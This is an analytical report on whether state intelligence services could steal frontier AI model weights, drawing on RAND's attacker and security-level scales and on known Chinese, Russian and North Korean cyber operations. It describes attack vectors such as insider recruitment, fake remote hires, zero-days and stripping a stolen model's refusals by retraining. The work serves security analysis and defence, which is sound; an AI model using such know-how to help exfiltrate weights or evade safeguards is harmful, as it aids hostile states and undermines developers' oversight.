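# Theft of frontier AI model weights by state intelligence services: how many capable states it could add, and how soon

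## What weight theft is and what has to be estimated

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the file that contains them. A frontier model is one at least as capable as the best models existing at the time. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build models at or near that level, and they spend enormous sums doing so. A state that cannot do the same might have its intelligence service steal a copy by breaking into a company's networks or recruiting an insider. Security specialists call the last step, moving the stolen data out of the company's systems, exfiltration.

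How many states theft could add to the group that holds frontier AI, and how soon, depends partly on whether spies could get into an AI company. It also depends on what a state gains from the stolen model, which is little if it has no hardware to run it on, and six months if it would have built an equal model six months later.

### Why weights are expensive to make and cheap to copy

A modern AI model is a neural network, in which layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. A weight is a number that records the strength of the connection between two units. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an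 assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks, such as writing code. The same experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The full cost of developing a model is higher, because the developer also pays to find out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute (chips and processing power) in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Final runs also made up a minority of this spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, roughly 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Spending has risen steeply since. Anthropic alone spent nearly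 $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that total includes the cost of serving customers.

A thief who copies the finished file skips all of this. A competent rival may skip some of it without stealing anything, because knowing which ideas worked at the frontier removes much of the need for experiments. Denain and Wu raise this possibility but find only weak support for it in the accounts of three companies.

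Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which for this purpose are the same thing as weights. They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Either version fits on one large hard drive, and the larger one takes about half a day to download over a one-gigabit line. However, weights that are easy to copy can still be hard to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, also put frontier models in the terabytes and noted that files of this size make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

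Inference is the running of a trained model to get outputs. It uses the weights without changing them, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. RAND lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights: compute for inference, and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. RAND's prices are out of date, but they show how the costs of training and inference compare. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those rates, spending on inference would equal the cost of training only after about 15 trillion tokens. Newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, so inference now takes a larger share of the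 compute, which would limit how much a thief with few chips could use a stolen model.

### Weights, know-how and outputs

Spies might also want a company's algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models. These exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes among them network designs, methods for cleaning training data and tricks for running models cheaply. Some can be stated briefly, and participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

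Stolen weights give a state "immediate, deployable capability", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, with no further research needed. A stolen technique can improve every model the state trains from then on, but only if it has the chips, data and engineers to train models. So a state with a strong AI industry may well prefer techniques, while a state with a weak one can do much more with weights. Because this report is about which states would newly join the frontier, it makes sense to count stolen weights.

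Stolen weights can also reveal some of the know-how that produced them, though how much is open to dispute. Banerjee (*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post) thinks a thief would learn little beyond the architecture unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, the thief could ask the model about them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It needs no break-in because ordinary customer access supplies the outputs. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House accused foreign entities of distillation on an industrial scale. The copier never holds the original weights and ends up with a different model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it depends on an existing, stronger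 model. In US Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) distinguished distillation from network intrusions and insider threats (harm done by people with legitimate access). She also warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft alone.

### Why a state would want them

The most obvious motive for stealing weights is to use the model without supervision. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights avoids these controls and can retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the likely uses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article about China, adds military and cyber operations. Secrecy probably matters as much as the missing safeguards, because no intelligence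 service wants to send its plans to a foreign company's servers.

A second reason is to close a technological gap. Both pieces argue that the best target for this is a model the developer uses internally and has not yet released. If such a model speeds up AI research several times over, a lagging state that stole it could use it to help build the next one. The Cipher Brief also describes how a thief short of chips could distil the stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power to run.

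A state might also steal a model to study it. The weights may reveal something about the model's design, and a private copy lets the state search for as long as it likes, without anyone noticing, for weaknesses in a system that a rival's companies or armed forces rely on.

These arguments are based on what a state would gain. Neither piece offers evidence of what any government has ordered, and Banerjee's is, by its own description, hastily written. The motives make attempts plausible but don't show how hard any particular state is trying.

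Reselling access looks like a poor reason to steal weights. Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut the original developer on price. If the stolen model were unreleased, the developer could release it and win the customers back. Selling the weights to other governments might bring in $100 million or more, but openly published models only a few months behind the frontier would hold the price down. Any public service would also expose the theft. A developer can train a model to respond in a recognizable way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on the suspect service. The price argument is weaker for China, which has large cloud companies, but the exposure argument applies fully. Exposure is also a reason not to publish the weights, since doing so would cause diplomatic damage. A quiet transfer to an ally avoids most of these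 problems, and it complicates the counting below.

### What counts as a capable actor

In this report, a capable actor is a state that can run a frontier model at useful scale, for its own ends, without the developer's permission. A government that rents access from an American company does not qualify, because the company can cut it off. A government that runs a freely downloadable model well behind the best does not qualify either. A state that steals a model once and cannot improve it will stop qualifying when that model falls well behind newer ones.

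The answer depends heavily on what "useful scale" means in the definition. At the low end, it means being able to run the model at all. A few data-centre servers can hold a file of a terabyte or two, and almost any government could buy or rent those. At the high end, it means having roughly as much computing capacity as the developers. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

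Estimates of how many AI agents a stock of chips can run help fill in the range between. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. Epoch AI's researchers calculate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, equate this to the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers. If the number scales in proportion, a state with one hundred-thousandth of those chips could run 330 to 1,700 agents. That is plenty for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory but far too few to transform an economy. The same researchers estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, or 11 to 58 times as many. A thief short of chips may therefore find the stolen model worth running only on problems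 that DeepSeek's model cannot solve.

Estimates of how many capable states theft could add can be compared only if they state what counts as capable. If the threshold is low, nearly every state that obtains the weights qualifies, so the estimate depends on which states can steal them. Most states don't have enough chips to meet a high threshold, however good their spies are.

### The four links

For theft to add a given state to the capable actors by a given date, four things must all be true of it.

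- It tries. Some states with the means may judge the diplomatic risk too high, or have better uses for their best operators.
- It succeeds by the date. This depends on the attacker's skill and the company's defences, both of which RAND rates on a five-level scale.
- It can use what it took, at whatever scale the bar requires.
- It would not have had the capability by then anyway, from its own laboratories, from distillation or from openly published models.

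The last condition gets harder to meet as time passes. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, acquiring the capability becomes worth the price for more actors.

An invented example illustrates the links. It starts with five states, none of them a capable actor today, and counts how many are capable at the end of 2029.

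| State | Tries? | Steals weights by the end of 2029? | Can run them at useful scale? | Would have lacked the capability without theft? | Thefts | New capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes, from two companies | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No, too few chips | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes, in 2027 | Yes | No, its own industry catches up in 2028 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
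| E | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

These four thefts add one new capable actor. State A's second theft may be a disaster for the company, but it adds no state to the list. B has a file it can't use at scale. C gained a year's head start, so it would be included in a count taken at the end of 2027, but not in one taken at the end of 2028 or later, when it would have been capable anyway. The number of states that theft adds therefore depends on the date of the count. It can fall as well as rise, because later dates give thieves more time to succeed but also give states more time to catch up without theft.

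Counting thefts can also understate the number of new actors. Suppose A passes a copy to an ally, F, which has chips but little or no AI industry. There are still four thefts, but there are now two new capable actors, and F never attacked anybody. For a state like F, receiving the copy replaces the first two links, and the last two still apply.

The links also tend to be correlated, which matters when estimating their probabilities. A state with a first-rate intelligence service is more likely than most to have a serious technology industry, and therefore chips. That makes the third link more likely to hold but the fourth less likely, because the same industry might have reached the frontier without theft.

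## Rating attackers and defenders on RAND's five-level scale

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out RAND's scale, which sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defended systems into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The numbers match by design, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. Later work has also used the scale, which makes it easier to compare assumptions across studies. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, for example, uses OC1 to OC5 to classify the attackers in its nine cyber risk scenarios.

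### How the study produced its ratings

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, six came from government national security work, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, mostly to find out which kinds of attack had worked in practice.

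From all this they compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: software flaws, stolen credentials, attacks on the system that controls access, and gaps that let an attacker avoid that system. The other five are weaknesses particular to AI software, interception of data or access to isolated networks, physical entry, suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting, coercing or planting people). The researchers included most vectors because they had found a successful real-world case. They included others because several experts knew of cases that are not public, or, mainly in the AI category, because most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely.

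The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each of the five operational capacities, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers drafted scores, sent them back for comment and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. The final scores are what the study calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than strict averages, partly because some experts gave ranges or only verbal comments. The researchers disregarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a group could not do something it had already done several times.

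Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. A given score may therefore rest on a few opinions. The study also did not test the scores against a real or simulated company. The scores are careful expert judgements from 2024, and nothing better seems to be public, but they deserve less confidence than measured success rates.

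### Attackers: OC1 to OC5

The 2024 study defines each operational capacity by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
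| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but fewer resources and less expertise | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
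| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

These are rough upper limits, so an operation falls in OC3 if it is about as capable as ten such professionals or somewhat less capable. Operations in each category can also do everything that those in lower categories can. The categories are points along a continuum, so for many operations the choice between OC3 and OC4 will be arbitrary.

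The scale rates operations, not states, so "an OC5 state" is shorthand for a state that could mount an OC5 operation if it cared enough about the target. According to RAND, the top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but mount only a handful at OC5. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to leaked documents. An OC5 state might well send an OC4 team after an AI model, and probably would if it ranked the model below, say, a rival's nuclear command system.

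The budgets leave out most of what makes the top two categories hard to reach. An OC4 operation draws on infrastructure already paid for by earlier operations, and on things only a government can provide, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND notes that a state with such capabilities can mount one more attack for far less than the capabilities cost to build. A government with $10 million but no serious cyber service can't buy an OC4 operation, so counting the states that could afford the budgets in the table would greatly overstate the number of capable attackers.

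Zero-days show how much an attacker's starting position matters. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, and RAND puts the price of one at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's entire budget, and the most expensive would exceed an OC3 operation's budget. Capable states keep a stock of them. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different kind of problem from one with two, because 50 may be enough to defeat the monitoring software and the backup defences too.

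OC3 awkwardly groups criminal syndicates, which have skill but no access, with disgruntled employees, who have access but usually much less skill. RAND puts them together because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. An intelligence service can have both skill and access by recruiting an employee and providing professional support. It makes sense to rate such an operation at OC4 or OC5, even if a single employee copies the weights.

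RAND's definitions use headcount, which is becoming a worse guide to skill. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations and concluded that AI capabilities are now too advanced for the simpler settings of earlier tests. They recommend tests in which active defenders try to detect and counter the attack, which suggests some caution about what a novice with AI agents could do to a well-guarded company. RAND's wording partly allows for AI agents, because one person whose agents perform like ten professionals is running an OC3 operation. But AI agents don't provide legal cover or a tap on a telephone network, so they probably help attackers reach OC3 more than OC4 or OC5.

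### What a feasibility score measures

Each score gives a range for the chance that a single operation could use one attack vector to make real progress towards stealing the weights from an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. If the vector is a way of defeating a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score assumes that the company has that defence.

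Social engineering, which means tricking employees into helping, scores 3 for OC1. Taken at face value, that score gives an amateur with $1,000 about an even chance of making useful progress this way. Their chance of stealing a frontier model is lower, because social engineering is only one step and the remaining steps are harder. If a theft needed four steps in a row, each with a 70 percent chance of success, it would succeed only about 24 percent of the time.

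Other considerations raise the odds. An attacker who fails by one route can try another, and several states may be trying at once. RAND warns that when many operations of a given category are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score. Attackers can also combine vectors in inventive ways, but the scores rate each vector in isolation. However, frontier AI companies are better defended than the average company in the scoring exercise, which lowers the odds. These adjustments are large and work in opposite directions, so arithmetic alone is not a sound way to turn the scores into a probability of theft.

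The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to act. The experts estimated the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would accept the cost and risk of doing so. A low score can therefore mean that a state could easily carry out an attack but would choose not to, and that choice could change if the weights became valuable enough.

The scores are more useful for comparing categories of attacker. A score of 4 or above means an operation has a better than 60 percent chance of succeeding with that vector. By that standard, OC1 operations would probably succeed with none of the 38 vectors, OC2 with 2, OC3 with 13, OC4 with 18 and OC5 with 29. Moving from the best criminals and insiders (OC3) to a standard state operation (OC4) adds only five vectors, while moving from there to a top-priority state operation (OC5) adds eleven. This count treats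 minor and major vectors alike, so I would not rely on it heavily, but it suggests that the number of states able to reach OC5 matters a great deal.

### Eight methods that only states can use

Nevo and colleagues identify eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Three involve physical access, two involve human intelligence, and the other three come from the categories for access control, AI-specific weaknesses, and access to data or networks. "Feasible" here means only a score above 1. For an OC4 operation, none of the eight scores above 3, and five score only 2. For OC5, both human intelligence vectors and one physical vector score 5.

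The study's table has nine vectors that score 1 for all the non-state categories, but the count in its summary is "about a dozen". The ninth is a military takeover of the site, which scores 2 at OC5 and 1 everywhere else. The most capable states have enough soldiers for a takeover, so the low score presumably reflects the consequences of using them.

At least some non-state attackers can also use the other 29 vectors, though states are generally better at them. The eight state-only vectors matter because a company can defend itself well against criminals without ever considering them, and RAND suspects that many companies haven't considered them.

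### Defenders: SL1 to SL5

RAND defines each security level by the operations a system can withstand. For each level it also gives a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to withstand those operations. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the one for SL4 includes everything in those for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Examples of what the benchmark adds | Independent security layers |
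|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard commercial security products | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, mandatory external reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Few central copies, copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme | Two |
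| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits on output rate built into hardware, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material | Eight |

The researchers assigned each security measure to a level by asking which attackers could use the vector it guards against. The measure went into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector. The researchers then worked with the experts to adjust the lists for interactions between measures. As a result, defences aimed specifically at the eight state-only vectors mostly first appear at SL4 or SL5. A company that implemented the full SL3 list and nothing more would have little protection designed for those vectors.

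Defenders reach SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and ordinary products sensibly, and SL2 by applying good practice everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 onwards, defenders must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access or ability. At SL4, they can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and have to build the protection into specialised hardware, which makes work considerably less convenient and productive.

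The growing number of layers is a response to attackers with many zero-days. For illustration, if an attacker gets through any one layer half the time and the layers fail independently, the attacker gets through two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. An attacker who beats each layer 80 percent of the time still gets through all eight in about 17 percent of attempts. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since a single administrator or a shared component may open several at once, so extra layers probably help less than these figures imply.

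In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". The main difficulty is that companies sell access to their models over the internet, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from the most capable states. Its proposed measures included a sealed device that could run a model for customers without ever releasing the weights. RAND left out measures that needed novel research, so the remaining work was mostly development and construction. It suggested that this might take about five years, probably with help from the national security community. Work on a draft standard for SL5 has since begun.

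### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and basic defences. They agreed much less about OC4, OC5 and the levels meant to stop them, which makes theft by states harder to estimate. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Reports put the leading AI companies at or just below SL3 in late 2026. If the first group is right, these companies are already close to safe and further hardening would change little. If the second group is right, hardening would still keep out states limited to OC4, but the few states capable of OC5 could steal the weights at any security level. RAND's scale falls between these two views, and treating it as settled would hide most of the uncertainty.

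Part of the disagreement probably comes from what different experts have seen. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, which defenders encounter all the time, but differed widely on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. People who rely on published cases will therefore tend to underrate the top attackers. This is a reason to give the pessimists somewhat more weight, although outsiders cannot check the secret cases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split in 2026. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered advanced physical protections essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

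The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Limits on how fast data can leave the system were just as contentious. Supporters thought they would be very useful and have little effect on legitimate use, while critics thought they would be ineffective and harm the service. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them, is valuable, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

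### Common misreadings

Probably the most common mistake is to treat meeting a benchmark as proof of security. RAND states that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every item for SL3 and still be vulnerable because it implemented some of them badly, and another could reach the same protection by different means. The lists are more useful for identifying inadequate security. A company that consistently falls short of the SL3 benchmark is unlikely to withstand OC3 operations.

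Averaging the strength of a company's defenses is also a mistake, because its security depends largely on the weakest route that an attacker can find and use. If a company has superb encryption but screens its staff poorly, a spy will target the staff. RAND makes the same point about forgotten copies of the weights, which an attacker can steal however well the company guards the main copy.

Giving a whole company a single number is also misleading. The levels apply to systems, and a company may guard an unreleased model more closely than one it already sells. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label the security of weights and algorithmic insights separately, and note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights.

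Weights can be stolen even from a correctly rated system. An SL4 system should "likely" stop "most" OC4 operations. If it stopped 95 percent of them, and 20 independent operations targeted it over several years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 percent. The definition of SL5 is weaker, since it requires only that one "could plausibly" claim such protection. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. Protecting weights is much harder for a company whose own government is willing to use force or legal power against it.

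An attacker rated above the defender does not always win. An SL3 company's defences were not designed to stop an OC4 operation, but some such operations will fail anyway. RAND's scores describe attacks on an SL1 company, and its levels describe what should happen when attacker and defender have the same number. RAND gives no probability of theft for the cases that matter most for counting states, which are OC4 and OC5 operations against a company near SL3 and OC5 operations against one at SL4.

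## Judging which states could carry out the theft

RAND's scale rates operations, so placing a state on it means estimating the best operation the state could mount against a target it badly wanted. Nobody outside the intelligence services can observe this directly, so an assessor has to infer it from official threat assessments, past operations that governments or companies have traced to a state, and indices that compare states' cyber power. Past operations deserve the most weight because they show what a state has done. Assessments and indices help mainly with states whose operations rarely become public, though the indices can be very misleading.

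### Threat assessments and indices

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) names four states in the cyber section of its latest annual threat assessment, published in March. It calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and Russia a persistent and advanced one, and it credits both with "premier" attack capabilities. It describes North Korea's programme as sophisticated and agile. It says Iran has done well against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents such as Albania. These descriptions suggest that China and Russia rank ahead of North Korea, with Iran last, but they don't match RAND's categories exactly. "Persistent" describes how often a state attacks rather than how good its best attack would be.

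The assessment covers only threats to the United States, so it doesn't rate Israel, Britain or France. It also cites few cases. MeriTalk reported that the 2025 edition cited both the Chinese compromise of US telecommunications companies and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain footholds in critical infrastructure for use in a crisis. The 2026 edition mentions neither, which BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* describes as a significant omission. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right*, also argue that the 2026 edition understates cyber risks. China's capacity presumably did not shrink between the two editions, so it makes sense to read them together.

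The best-known index of state cyber power is a poor guide to which states could break into an AI company. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), still the newest edition, ranked 30 states on eight objectives, from surveillance at home to setting technical standards. The United States, China, Russia and Britain ranked highest overall, but on collecting foreign intelligence, Russia came tenth, behind South Korea and Canada, and North Korea came 25th. Israel was 19th overall, one place behind New Zealand.

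Voo and colleagues' index gives states higher scores for pursuing many objectives, and they concluded that public data could not show how technically complex an operation was. They also warn that secretive states will rank too low, and they suspect China, Israel, Iran and North Korea in particular of hiding what they can do.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, sorts states into tiers instead. In 2021 it put the United States alone in the first tier and China, Russia, Israel, Britain, France, Canada and Australia in the second, Breaking Defense (2021) reported. Iran and North Korea were in the third tier, according to an OODA Loop commentary that argues against relying on tiered rankings at all. A second volume covered ten more states. None reached the first tier, and Germany and the Netherlands were the strongest, according to Asia Pacific Defence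 Reporter. These tiers fit the record of known operations better than the index does, but they also reflect factors such as a country's digital economy and alliances, which matter less for a single theft.

### China

China's state hackers work for the Ministry of State Security (the civilian intelligence service), the armed forces, or private contractors that serve both. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026 and worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the ministry and the military. It ran a platform that scanned the internet for targets and a network that relayed traffic through intermediate machines. US authorities seized the group's internet domains in August 2026. *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists the group's targets as NASA, the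 Federal Reserve, the National Institutes of Health, the Senate and three government departments.

In March 2025 the US Justice Department alleged that another Chinese contractor, i-Soon, had charged security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Work at that price is well short of OC5, but contractors matter to the rating because they leave behind tools and infrastructure that a more ambitious operation can use, and they free the state's best people for harder targets.

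The most quoted figure for the size of China's hacking workforce comes from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. He told Congress in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if all of those staff worked only on China. RAND takes this to imply more than 175,000 hackers. The estimate is very rough, because Wray was arguing for resources and the figure presumably mixes elite specialists with people doing routine work. But an OC5 operation needs about 1,000 people, less than one percent of 175,000. Even if the true number is ten times lower, China would have enough people for several such operations, provided that enough of them are skilled.

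China also has an unusual way of learning about software flaws. Since September 2021 it has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the Ministry of State Security has access to these reports. This access probably adds to China's stock of zero-days.

Of the publicly known operations, the theft of a Microsoft signing key, discovered in 2023, is probably the closest to stealing weights. A company's systems use a secret signing key to produce digital passes, and anyone who has the key can forge passes that those systems accept. A Chinese group used the stolen key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least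 six weeks, and the State Department took about a month to notice. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the intrusion and called it preventable. It also reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

A Chinese service took one of the most sensitive secrets of one of the world's largest technology companies, and the company could not work out afterwards how it was stolen. The comparison with weights is imperfect, because a key is tiny and so much easier to take unnoticed than terabytes of weights. The review board also noted evidence linking the group to the 2009 intrusions at Google and dozens of other companies, which would give it well over a decade of experience against technology firms.

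In the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, China showed a different kind of capacity by keeping access to many large telecommunications companies at once, apparently for years. The intruders took customers' call records in bulk, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The campaign became public in autumn 2024, and by the end of that year US officials had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims. US and allied agencies later traced the activity back to at least 2021. Access to a telecommunications network is also useful for reaching other targets.

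OC5 seems clearly the right rating for China. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) concludes that China's cyber apparatus now rivals America's in sophistication and scale. China-affiliated hackers also target the industry that develops frontier AI. The security company CrowdStrike found that they posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

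### Russia

Russia has fewer people and less money than China, but its best known operation is at least as impressive as any of China's. In September 2019 its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many organisations use to manage their networks. By early 2020 the SVR had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, which about 18,000 customers installed. It then picked out the victims it cared about, including nine US federal agencies and around 100 companies, and took emails and other internal data. The SVR had been inside SolarWinds for about 15 months when the security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, after the intruders had stolen some of FireEye's hacking tools.

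Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2021 that his company believed more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. If that estimate is right, the staffing matches RAND's definition of OC5 almost exactly. But Microsoft was a victim and had some reason to prefer a high estimate. The operators' patience and selectivity are better evidence of OC5 capability. They had access to thousands of networks but exploited only a small fraction, which kept the operation quiet.

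The same service got into Microsoft's corporate email in late November 2023. It guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, then reached the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. In March the company said the intruders had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code repositories.

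Password guessing alone would suggest OC2, since many individual criminals can do it. But a capable state will use a simple method if it works, so the technique in a known case sets a minimum for the attacker's capacity and is little evidence of the maximum. Voo and colleagues similarly note that an operation's complexity depends on what is needed to achieve its objective. The Microsoft case is better evidence about the defenders, because a very large company with a strong security staff had left a test account open.

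Russia also has a strong tradition of recruiting and running human agents, which matters because several of the methods that only states can use involve people and physical access. The main doubt is whether its services have capacity to spare, because the war in Ukraine takes up much of their attention and an OC5 operation against an AI company would compete for the same specialists.

### North Korea and Iran

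North Korea is harder to place because its operations are mostly meant to make money. Its cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). About $1.5 billion of that was stolen from the exchange Bybit. The thieves got in by compromising the computer of a developer at a company whose software Bybit used to manage its funds. This took careful planning against a target with every reason to be on guard, so it is good evidence for placing North Korea at OC4.

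OC5 looks out of reach for North Korea. RAND cites estimates that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A single OC5 operation with the full billion-dollar budget would use 15 months to two and a half years of that spending. The stolen cryptocurrency could pay for more, but the regime wants it for weapons, and money alone can't provide access that takes decades to accumulate.

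North Korea does have one method unusually well suited to infiltrating AI companies. Thousands of its IT workers apply for remote jobs abroad under false or stolen identities, often with helpers in the target country who receive the company laptop. Most seem to want the salary, but some do more. In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 found that it had hired one as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed a background check and four video interviews, and the company caught him only when he began loading malware onto his new laptop. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that one of these schemes had exposed export-controlled technical data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

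The U.S. Intelligence Community says that North Korea's growing use of such insiders threatens targets with stronger defences. Getting a candidate hired as a remote engineer gives weaker access than recruiting someone who already works with the weights, because a new hire will probably have no access to them. But the method is cheap enough to try hundreds of times, and other states could copy it.

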